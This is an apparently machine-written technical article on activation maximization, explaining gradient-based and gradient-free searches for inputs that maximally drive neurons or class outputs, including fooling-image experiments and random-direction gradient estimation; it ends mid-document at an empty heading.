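# Activation maximization without gradients: searching for the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or class

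## Activation maximization and why it uses backpropagation

Activation maximization is a way to find out what a part of a neural network detects. A researcher picks one unit of a trained network and searches for the input that activates it most strongly. For a network that takes images, the result is an image that people can look at. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Much of the later literature calls it feature visualization.

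Activation maximization was modeled on an experiment in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and they found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The same experiment can be done on an artificial network, and because the network's equations are known, a computer can calculate how to change the picture to raise the response. The standard method does this with backpropagation, which needs full access to the network. Outsiders don't have that access to a model behind a company's API, and nobody has it to a neuron in a brain. In those cases the search can use only the responses to the inputs it has tried.

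### Units, activations and class outputs

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such sum with its nonlinearity, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Once training has set the weights and they are fixed, every neuron is a function of the network's input.

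Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images when activation maximization was being developed, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The grid of activations from one such set is called a channel. An image classifier ends with one output per class. These raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The target unit can be a neuron, a whole channel, a class logit, or a learned direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Its activation on input x is written f(x).

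The simplest experiment would be to run a large photo collection through the network and keep the pictures with the highest f(x). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the collection may not contain the images that would activate the unit most. They also note that if a photo of a bird on a branch ranks highest, we can't tell whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. An image built up from random pixels to raise f(x) contains fewer incidental details.

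### The objective and gradient ascent

Written down, the problem is

x* = argmax f(x),

where argmax means "the x at which f is largest". As it stands this often has no solution. Multiply every pixel value by ten and many units respond roughly ten times as strongly, so the search would run off toward infinite contrast. Researchers therefore limit x in some way. Erhan and colleagues held its norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, at a constant ρ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, subtracted a penalty λ‖x‖² from the score instead, with λ setting the price of a large norm. Both are cases of a more general recipe:

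x* = argmax [f(x) − R(x)],

where R, the regularizer, is any function that is large for inputs the researcher wants to avoid.

The usual way to look for x* is gradient ascent. The gradient, written ∇, is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when that one number rises slightly. Starting from some x, often random noise, the search repeats the step

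x ← x + η ∇[f(x) − R(x)],

with a small step size η. Training a network uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: there the weights move and the data stay put, while here the weights are frozen and the input moves. There is no guarantee of reaching the highest peak. The activation of a deep unit is a bumpy function of its input, and gradient ascent climbs whichever hill it happens to start on.

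For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, and activation f = max(0, 2a − b). Let the penalty be half the squared norm, ½(a² + b²), and let the step size be η = 0.5. Wherever 2a − b is positive, the activation has derivatives 2 and −1. Subtracting the penalty's derivatives, a and b, gives the full gradient, (2 − a, −1 − b). At the starting point (1, 0), the gradient is (1, −1), and adding half of it moves the input to (1.5, −0.5). The gradient there is (0.5, −0.5), so the next step moves the input to (1.75, −0.75).

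| Step | Input (a, b) | Activation | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | (1.75, −0.75) | 4.25 | 2.4375 |
| limit | (2, −1) | 5 | 2.5 |

Every step halves the remaining distance to (2, −1), where the gradients of the activation and the penalty cancel. Those coordinates are the unit's weights. Erhan and colleagues point out that, for first-layer units in general, the best input of a given norm is proportional to the weights, so no search is necessary. The best input for a deeper unit can't be read from its weights in this way, so it has to be found by search.

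If the same search starts at (−1, 0), 2a − b is −2 and the rectifier outputs zero. Small changes to a or b don't alter that output, so both derivatives of the activation are zero. Only the penalty still changes the input, shrinking it to (−0.5, 0), then (−0.25, 0), and so on toward a blank input, and the unit never turns on. One remedy is to maximize the sum before the nonlinearity, which is what Erhan and colleagues meant by "activation". The derivatives of 2a − b are 2 and −1 everywhere, so a single step from (−1, 0) leads to (0.5, −0.5), where the sum is 1.5 and the unit is on. But this fixes only the last nonlinearity, and the gradient is still zero if all the neurons that feed the unit are off.

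### One backward pass for every pixel

In the example, the derivatives could be read off the formula. Computing the activation of a unit deep in a network from the pixels of a photograph takes millions of operations or more. Backpropagation organizes the chain rule of calculus so that one sweep through those operations computes the derivatives.

In the small example, the forward pass computes z = 2a − b, which is 2 at the starting point, and then f = max(0, z). The backward pass starts at the output. Since z is positive, f changes one for one with z, so the derivative of f with respect to z is 1. In turn, z changes by 2 for each unit of a and by −1 for each unit of b. Multiplying along each path gives the derivatives of f, which are 2 × 1 = 2 for a and −1 × 1 = −1 for b. Both results use the rectifier's derivative, which the computer calculates only once. In a deep network, nearly all the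 work is shared in this way, because the paths from different pixels to the unit run through the same later layers.

Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for passing derivatives back through each kind of layer in a convolutional network. A convolution passes derivatives back by convolving them with the flipped filter. A rectifier passes a derivative back unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends the whole derivative to the position that held that value. The result at the input is an array the same shape as the image, with one derivative for every color value of every pixel.

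For a function with one output, backpropagation computes the gradient with at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many inputs, such as pixels, there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the constant as less than 6 and typically 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as often 4 to 5. Backpropagation also uses memory, since the computer must store the intermediate values of the forward pass or compute them again.

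Anyone who can run the network can estimate a derivative without calculus by raising one input number by a small amount h, running the network again, and dividing the change in activation by h. This is called a one-sided finite difference. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating the full gradient this way takes 150,529 forward passes, one for the unchanged image and one for each number. Backpropagation computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

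A search takes many steps, which widens the gap. Over 2,560 steps, a setting from the 2017 literature, finite differences would need about 385 million forward passes. Backpropagation would need the equivalent of at most 15,360, even with the constant at 6. On a machine that runs a thousand passes a second, finite differences would take four and a half days and backpropagation about fifteen seconds. Four days might be tolerable for one image of one unit, but networks have thousands of units.

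### Why unconstrained ascent yields noise

Gradients take little compute, but following them does not by itself produce useful images. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues maximize the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard classifier, with no constraint on the image. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained static. Gradient ascent from a real photograph can fail in a related way by producing an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the network assigns to a different class.

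Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose each derivative has a size of about 0.01, and the search moves each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 in its favorable direction. To a first approximation, each change contributes 0.0001, and together they raise the activation by about 15. A pattern too faint to notice can therefore affect the activation more than a visible object. Training does little to prevent this because it uses only natural images, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images.

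Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace much of the noise to pooling and to strided convolutions, which move their filter several pixels at a time. Both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient during the backward pass. With max-pooling, this can happen because one position in each window receives the entire derivative and its neighbors receive none. Following this gradient builds the checkerboard into the image. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect, and careful tuning of the step size did not remove it.

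### History: a search for better constraints, 2009 to 2025

Erhan and colleagues began with very small images, training deep belief nets and stacked denoising auto-encoders without labels on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 × 12. They started each search from random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the dataset's average norm. They tried nine random starts, and most led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit, which surprised them because a third-layer unit computes such an irregular function. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single optimum, and they suspected that the method had worked so well because the data were so simple.

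Simonyan and colleagues moved to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and maximized a class logit minus a penalty on the image's squared norm. They avoided the softmax probability because it can also rise when other classes' scores fall. The resulting images showed recognizable aspects of a class, often several at once, but a norm penalty doesn't specifically suppress high-frequency noise.

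Most of the papers that followed proposed some new regularizer. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several, on the grounds that earlier images had been hard to recognize. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so penalizes static. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. In that case the update becomes

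x ← r(x) + η ∇f(x),

where r is the blur or some other clean-up operation. Nobody needs to differentiate r, so the constraint can be a procedure with no gradient at all, even when the ascent itself depends on one.

Olah and colleagues arrange these methods by how strongly they regularize the image, from no regularization at one end to real dataset images at the other. Penalties on high frequencies are near the weak end, and they suppress genuine edges along with the noise. Transformation robustness is a stronger constraint. The program randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so only patterns that survive small movements build up. Learned priors are the strongest of the three, but the viewer can no longer be sure which parts of the picture come from the target network and which from the prior.

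Their own method combined random transformations with a change of coordinates. The search adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of waves that span the whole image, after scaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It ran for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. The scaling is essential because an unscaled Fourier transform amounts to a rotation of the space of images, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path in rotated coordinates.

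Hand-made regularizers improve the local texture of an image more than its overall layout. A search for "bell pepper" could still return bits of shiny green skin scattered across the frame, because adding another bit is an easy way to raise the activation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, dealt with this by giving up pixels as the thing to adjust. They took a generator G, a network already trained to turn a vector of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and searched for the vector, or code, y that maximizes

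f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

The gradient runs backward from the target unit to the image, then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, between zero and three standard deviations, which improved the images considerably. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search tends to move from one plausible picture to another.

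A generator trained on photographs might make any unit look as if it detected photogenic objects. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. For one network they cut the altered images into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the color channels, and for a third they blurred the images. With the same generator throughout, the images produced for units of altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes were often coherent. This is good evidence that the target network shapes the image, though it does not rule out a contribution from the generator. The generator also did poorly on faces, and image quality fell when the target network's architecture differed from that of CaffeNet, whose internal features the generator had been trained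 to invert.

Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was. They chose their settings by the quality of the resulting images.

Researchers were still using the gradient method in 2025. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent in Fourier coordinates on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. They visualized both class logits and channels in intermediate layers. The images for "ladybug" had red-and-black spots in all four models, though the transformer's were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier coordinates with suppressing noise, but their printed update is plain gradient ascent without frequency scaling, so the random transformations they also apply may deserve more of the credit.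 They report that the search gets harder as models grow and that gradients are less informative in large transformers.

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used ascent with a total-variation penalty to check a classifier of lung ultrasound scans. The resulting images showed features that clinicians look for, such as the vertical streaks known as B-lines for COVID-19 and evenly spaced horizontal lines for healthy lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the scan, which resemble B-lines and could mislead the classifier. The classifier's 94% accuracy on its training data would not alone have revealed this problem.

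### Where backpropagation is unavailable or not enough

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, even with access to all the weights. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each into a vector. Backpropagation gives a derivative for every number in that vector, but a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. According to *ContextBench* (2025), early workarounds that relaxed tokens into continuous vectors were only partly successful, and on smaller models. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) also attributes the earlier failure to extend the method to language to the discrete input, and it searches over whole tokens instead. Token search can produce the text equivalent of noise. According to *ADAPT* (2026), searching without a constraint usually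 returns gibberish that mixes languages, scripts and punctuation.

Some systems contain a step that has no useful derivative. One example is a spiking neuron, which imitates biological cells by either firing or staying silent. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the exact derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. A rectifier doesn't cause this problem because it has only a single kink at zero. For spiking neurons, *Towards Efficient Deep Spiking Neural Networks Construction with Spiking Activity based Pruning* (2024) describes the usual workaround, a surrogate gradient, in which the backward pass replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−αx)), where α sets the steepness. The search then follows the slope of a function that only resembles the network, so a change to the input that seems to help on the smooth curve may have no effect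 on the real spikes. The same difficulty arises in any pipeline that rounds its values or outputs only the winning class.

A user of a commercial API cannot compute the derivatives, even though they may well exist. The backward pass needs the weights and the intermediate values of every layer, but an API returns only an output, which might be a set of class scores, a label, or some text. Nguyen and colleagues say in their 2019 survey that interpretability work often assumes access to a network's parameters and architecture. Without that access, the user can submit an input, look at the score, and choose the next input.

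Gradients are also unavailable for a neuron in a brain, because the experimenter has no equations to differentiate. The search can use only an electrode's recording of how strongly the cell fires for each picture. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes XDream, a method for this case that keeps the image generator but uses a genetic algorithm to choose the codes. XDream reliably produced images that strongly drove neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

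## Choosing the score to maximize and the space to search

A gradient-free search can find different inputs depending largely on which score it maximizes and which inputs it is allowed to propose. The choice of score depends on how much of the model the researcher can see.

### Four levels of access

Any unit can be the target, with or without gradients, as long as the researcher can read its activation. When gradients are available, gradient ascent is usually the most efficient method. A neuroscientist recording from visual cortex with an electrode has activations but no gradients, as does an engineer whose network contains spiking neurons.

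If an API returns only logits or probabilities, the search can target only class outputs. Gradient-free search doesn't need an activation's derivatives, but it does need the activation itself, and such an API doesn't return the activations of neurons inside the network. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, which reads only probabilities, with three others that describe in words what an image classifier has learned. All three need the model's weights, and two also need a set of images to run through it. UNBOX needs neither, but it can describe only classes.

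Some APIs return only the top label. The score is then 1 for the target label and 0 for any other. Almost every starting image scores 0, however close it is to getting the target label, so the scores can't guide the search. One workaround is to start from an image that already has the target label, add random noise to it many times, and count how often the label stays the same. This count is a graded score, but each candidate now takes many queries instead of one.

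### Why a logit is a better score than a probability

For an inner neuron, the obvious score is its activation. A channel produces a grid of activations, which the researcher must first reduce to one number. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* uses the value at the center of the grid.

For a class, the choice is between the logit and the probability. If z_j is the logit of class j, softmax gives class c the probability

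p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (5, 1, 1) and another the logits (3, −6, −6). The first class has a probability of 0.965 for the first image and 0.9998 for the second. A search that maximizes probability would prefer the second image, even though the class's own logit has fallen from 5 to 3, because the other two logits have fallen much further. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximizing the probability as well as the logit, and the probability gave less striking images.

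Probabilities also change very little near 0 and 1, even when the logit changes a lot. With the other two logits fixed at 1, raising the target's logit from 10 to 12 moves its probability from 0.99975 to 0.99997. An API that rounds to three decimals would return 1.000 both times, so the score would not improve. At the start of the search, a classifier with 1,000 classes may give the target a probability of one in a million. Making the target ten times as likely would then add only 0.000009, and Carnemolla and colleagues' program counts any change of up to 0.0001 as no change.

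Taking the logarithm fixes the flatness near zero, since every tenfold rise in probability then adds the same amount, about 2.3. It does little near 1, where the log probability is also almost flat. The log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], avoid the flatness at both ends. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2 to the target's logit adds exactly 2 to its log-odds. But neither formula can restore digits that the API has rounded away, and neither helps with the first problem. In the three-class example, the log-odds rise from 3.3 to 8.3 while the logit falls. A full list of probabilities determines the differences between logits but not their common level, so the API's output isn't enough to calculate the logit itself.

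Whether to take the logarithm also depends on the search algorithm. An algorithm that only ranks candidates behaves the same with or without it, because the logarithm preserves their order. The logarithm matters for algorithms that use the size of the differences between scores, such as those that estimate a gradient.

Maximizing a class's probability suits a researcher who wants to know what makes the classifier choose that class over all the others. The logit is better for finding out what the class output itself responds to.

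### Pixels, codes, prompts and tokens

The search space is the set of inputs the search may propose. Common search spaces differ in size and in the kind of input they favor.

| Search space | What the search changes | Size | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Every color value of the image | 150,528 numbers at 224 × 224 pixels | None, so most points are static |
| Generator codes | The vector that a generator turns into an image | A few thousand numbers | Toward the generator's training images |
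| Prompts | A description that a text-to-image model draws | Often one sentence | Toward things that people describe in words |
| Tokens | The text that a language model reads | About 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, for a vocabulary of 50,000 | None, so most points are gibberish |

A smaller space usually takes fewer queries to search, but the search can't return anything outside it. If a unit responds to a faint texture that the generator never produces, a search over the generator's codes will miss it and may return the nearest thing it can produce. Searching over prompts is even more restrictive, because many visual patterns have no name.

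A generator doesn't guarantee natural images either. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They considered pixel space too large for an evolutionary search alone, so they searched the 7,056 numbers that the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, turns into an image. They wanted one image that matched the titles of ten famous paintings. They scored each candidate by its worst match, because in an average, excellent matches to a few titles could hide poor matches to the rest.

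The search found an image that looked like none of the paintings but matched their titles with scores of 0.32 to 0.38, while the paintings themselves scored 0.27 to 0.33. A decoder turns any vector into an image, including vectors that no real picture would produce. Clipping the code, as the 2016 generator method does, reduces this problem.

### The fooling images of 2014

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) report the best-known case of a search that achieved high scores without producing the recognizable images they had hoped for. They evolved images for two classifiers using only the output probabilities. The classifiers were LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

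The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the current best in every class where it gets a higher probability. One query therefore tests an image against all 1,000 classes, and mutating a poor lizard image can produce the best starfish image so far.

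Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm in two search spaces. The direct encoding stored each pixel value separately. It started from random noise, and each mutation at first changed about 10% of the values. The indirect encoding used compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which are small networks that take a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and output its color, so the same few weights determine the whole picture. Their neurons apply functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian of x makes the picture symmetric because it has the same value at equal distances left and right of the center, and a sine of y makes the picture repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changed both the weights and the wiring, starting from networks with no hidden neurons.

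On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes it produced images with at least 99% confidence, most of which looked like television static. The CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it classified correctly.

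The CPPN images were patterns rather than objects, but many contained features of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from an image, the network's confidence often dropped slightly, so the repetition arose partly because it raised the confidence, not just because CPPNs tend to produce repetition. The images were therefore informative about the class outputs.

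The search space contained recognizable images, but the score did not require the search to find them. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already evolved recognizable objects with CPPNs by choosing the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these often matched the name people had given them. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy, and a search can end up anywhere in that region.

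Using probability as the score may also have affected the results. Confidence was low for dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a high probability for "Japanese spaniel" requires a low score for "Blenheim spaniel", and that evolution had trouble finding images that separated the two. A search on logits would not have this requirement. They also suggest that the network was harder to fool about dogs and cats because it had seen more of them in training.

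### What later work found

AlexNet is now long out of date. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated these experiments on it and extended them to ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper also introduced a simpler search, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen color value at a time, and keeps each change that raises the target's probability. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

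| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of pixels | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Evolution of pixels | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Evolution of CPPNs | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Evolution of CPPNs | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original settings, the AlexNet results were close to those of 2014. With a larger population and about six times as many queries, the direct encoding rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, so its poor 2014 results came largely from the search's budget and settings. SPOOF gives stronger evidence that a search can raise the score despite the size of pixel space. Its 50,000 queries can test at most a third of an image's color values, and its final images are scatters of dots that differ from plain black in less than 4% of their pixels.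 The medians slightly overstate SPOOF's success, since its mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.42% because it did poorly on a minority of classes.

Retraining has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training data as an extra class and trained new networks. This barely helped on MNIST, where the median confidence of newly evolved images stayed above 97% for 12 of the 14 retrained networks. On ImageNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues found that retraining gave little protection on ImageNet, except for ResNet-50 against evolved pixels. They retrained only the final layer, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

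Psychologists have since tested whether people can recognize the 2014 images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random label from the set. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found much weaker agreement when people chose from more labels. With all 48 labels, people agreed with the network on about 10% of images, where guessing would give 2%.

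Dujmović and colleagues then tested ten of the images with rival labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For an orange curve that AlexNet classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while people who saw random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. A few images, such as a chain-link fence, look like their class. For most of the others, people seem to guess from color and shape, which narrow the options but don't identify the object.

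### The query budget and the natural-image baseline

The researcher also has to decide how many queries to make, and the time each one takes varies widely. A forward pass through an image classifier takes milliseconds, whereas each step of Carnemolla and colleagues' search takes about 15 seconds, because a text-to-image model has to draw the picture and a language model has to revise the prompt. They allow up to 1,000 steps per class, so a full run takes just over four hours. Freiberger and colleagues' search ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or roughly 558,000 images. Experiments on living brains are typically limited to between 100 and 10,000 pictures, because the recording doesn't stay stable for longer.

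When queries take little time or compute, it is sensible to run a few trial searches, plot the best score against the number of queries, and set the budget a little beyond the point where the curve flattens. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) allowed 10,000 images per unit, and the activation in their example leveled off after about 6,000. Gupta and colleagues tripled SPOOF's budget for the retrained networks because confidence scores were still rising at 50,000 queries. The budget must also cover any restarts and, if the responses are noisy, repeated measurements.

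The figures of 2,000 and 8,000 queries per class for the 2014 experiments are totals of 2 million and 8 million queries divided by 1,000 classes. Because MAP-Elites tests every image against every class, a search for a single class might need far more queries than these averages.

The baseline for any search is the highest score found by spending the same number of queries on natural images. Photographs need no generator or tuning and are already natural, so a search that scores lower than this baseline offers no benefit. The number of images must match because the best score in a larger sample tends to be higher. For the "goldfish" output of CaffeNet, Xiao and Kreiman found a top activation of 30.67 among 10,000 random ImageNet photographs and 40.55 among all 1,431,167. They report that the best score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so improving it further by random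 sampling soon takes many more images.

Relative activation is an image's score divided by the score of the best image in the whole collection, which makes units with different ranges comparable. For this unit, the 10,000 random photographs reach 30.67/40.55, or about 0.76. A search with the same budget has to exceed 0.76 to beat that baseline, and 1 to beat every photograph in ImageNet. Relative activation works poorly with probabilities, since the best photograph may score close to the maximum of 1.

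The baseline photographs should also be varied, because a narrow set would make the search look better than it is. When Xiao and Kreiman drew them from only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, as experiments on the brain often do, the photographs' best scores for units in later layers were significantly lower.

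## Recovering a gradient from scores alone

If backpropagation can't supply the direction for gradient ascent, there are two ways to approximate it. One is to query the target at points around the current input and estimate the slope from the scores. The other is to train a second network to imitate the target and backpropagate through that network.

### Slopes in random directions

Finite differences that change one number at a time need a query for every pixel before the search can take a step. A random-direction estimate changes all the numbers at once. Let z be the point the search has reached, either an image or a generator's code, let d be the count of numbers in it, and let f(z) be its score. Draw a direction u, a list of d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small σ, the slope of the score along u is roughly

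[f(z + σu) − f(z − σu)] / 2σ.

Multiplying this slope by u gives a vector that points along u if the score rises that way and in the opposite direction if it falls. The gradient estimate is the average of these vectors over n random directions:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [f(z + σuᵢ) − f(z − σuᵢ)] uᵢ / 2σ.

It takes 2n queries, in n pairs.

The earlier unit, with activation max(0, 2a − b), provides an example at the point (1, 0) with σ = 0.1. Along u = (1, −1), the two queries return 2.3 and 1.7, so the slope is 3 and the vector is (3, −3). Along u = (1, 1), they return 2.1 and 1.9, so the slope is 1 and the vector is (1, 1). The average of the two vectors is (2, −1), which is the gradient. These two directions recover it exactly because they are perpendicular and have the right length, whereas random directions recover it only on average.

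Machine learning researchers also call this method an evolution strategy, because the perturbed inputs resemble a population of mutants whose scores determine the next step. Xiao and Kreiman include both a genetic algorithm and a finite-difference gradient estimator in XDream.

### The gradient of a smoothed score

When σ is not tiny, the estimator measures the slope of a blurred version of the score,

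f_σ(z) = E[f(z + σu)],

where E means the average over u. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, work he later published with Spokoiny, analyzes this Gaussian smoothing in detail.

To find the gradient of f_σ, write w = z + σu for the perturbed point. The average then becomes an integral of f(w) times a normal density centered on z. Since z appears only in the density, we can differentiate without knowing any derivative of f. The density's logarithm has derivative (w − z)/σ², or u/σ, and so

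∇f_σ(z) = E[f(z + σu) u] / σ.

This formula uses one query per direction, but it is very noisy. With a score of 30 and σ = 0.01, each term is about 3,000 times u, and the useful signal is a small imbalance among these large terms. Subtracting f(z) from each score removes most of the noise, and it leaves the average unchanged because u averages to zero. Since u and −u are equally likely, taking the mean of the formula for u and the formula for −u gives the paired form. Pairing also cancels the effect of the score's curvature within each pair.

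Smoothing can give a direction where the true gradient is zero. At (−1, 0), the example unit is off and backpropagation returns (0, 0). With σ = 1, some perturbed points turn the unit on, and the smoothed gradient is about (0.37, −0.19), which points toward higher activation. With σ = 0.1, almost no perturbed points do, and the smoothed gradient is nearly zero. The same effect makes the estimator usable on spiking neurons and other systems whose output jumps.

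### Accuracy and the number of dimensions

A linear score shows how good the estimate is. Let the score be g·z, the sum of the products of matching entries, so that the true gradient is g everywhere. Then σ cancels, and one pair gives the estimate (g·u)u. Because a normal distribution looks the same from every angle, we can rotate the axes until g lies along the first one. The squared length of the estimate is then

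‖g‖² u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²).

On average, u₁⁴ is 3 and each of the other d − 1 products is 1, which makes the mean squared length (d + 2)‖g‖². The estimate itself averages to g, so its mean squared error is ‖g‖² less than that, or (d + 1)‖g‖². Averaging over n independent directions divides the error by n:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = (d + 1)‖g‖² / n.

Since the search sets its own step size, the direction of the estimate matters more than its length. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The estimate's component along g averages ‖g‖, while its typical total length is ‖g‖√(1 + (d + 1)/n). Dividing one by the other gives

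cosine ≈ √(n / (n + d + 1)).

With 20 pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.07 for a code of 4,096 numbers and 0.01 for an image of 150,528, so nearly all of each step is perpendicular to the true gradient.

Sideways movement is harmless when the score is perfectly linear, but it can lower a curved score, so the search has to take shorter steps. If the score curves downward equally in every direction, the gain from the best step along ĝ equals the gain from the best step along the true gradient times the squared cosine of the angle between them. The last row of the table uses this rule to convert exact steps into queries.

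| | Code, d = 4,096 | Pixels, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with 20 pairs | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.5 | 1,366 | 50,177 |
| Queries to gain as much as one exact step on a curved score | about 8,200 | about 301,000 |

Searching codes instead of pixels therefore takes about 37 times fewer queries. Random directions don't save any more in this worst case, since ordinary finite differences, which change one number at a time, find the whole gradient of the code with 4,097 queries. But random directions let the search start moving after 40 queries. They also do much better than the last row suggests if the score curves in only a few directions, because most sideways movement then has little effect.

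### Choosing σ when scores are noisy

For a smooth score without noise, a smaller σ gives a more accurate estimate. Nesterov bounds the difference between the smoothed gradient and the true one by σ²L(d + 4)²/6, where L limits how fast the curvature changes. The dimension appears because a perturbation σu has length about σ√d, so even with a modest σ, the test points are far from z.

Noise pushes the other way. Suppose each query returns the true score plus independent noise with standard deviation τ. Dividing the difference by 2σ magnifies the noise, and for a linear score the mean squared error becomes

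[(d + 1)‖g‖² + dτ²/(2σ²)] / n.

The two terms are about equal when σ = τ/(√2‖g‖). If a neuron's responses vary by 3 spikes from one showing to the next, and its firing changes by at most 2 spikes per unit of distance in the code, this σ is about 1.1. At σ = 0.1, noise would cause over 100 times as much error as the random choice of directions. It is sensible to measure τ by showing one input repeatedly, then increase σ until the differences between paired scores clearly exceed the noise.

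The formula also shows that extra queries are better used to test new directions than to measure the same pair again, because new directions reduce both terms while repetition reduces only the noise term. Repetition doesn't help at all with an API that rounds its scores. If σ is too small to change the last digit, the estimated slope is zero every time.

Some noise can be the same in both queries. If the score is an average over random crops of an image, for example, the program can use the same crops for z + σu and z − σu, and most of the noise cancels. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that σ can then be arbitrarily close to zero. An experimenter recording from a brain can't repeat the same noise in both queries, because it is different every time the neuron responds.

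### How many queries theory requires

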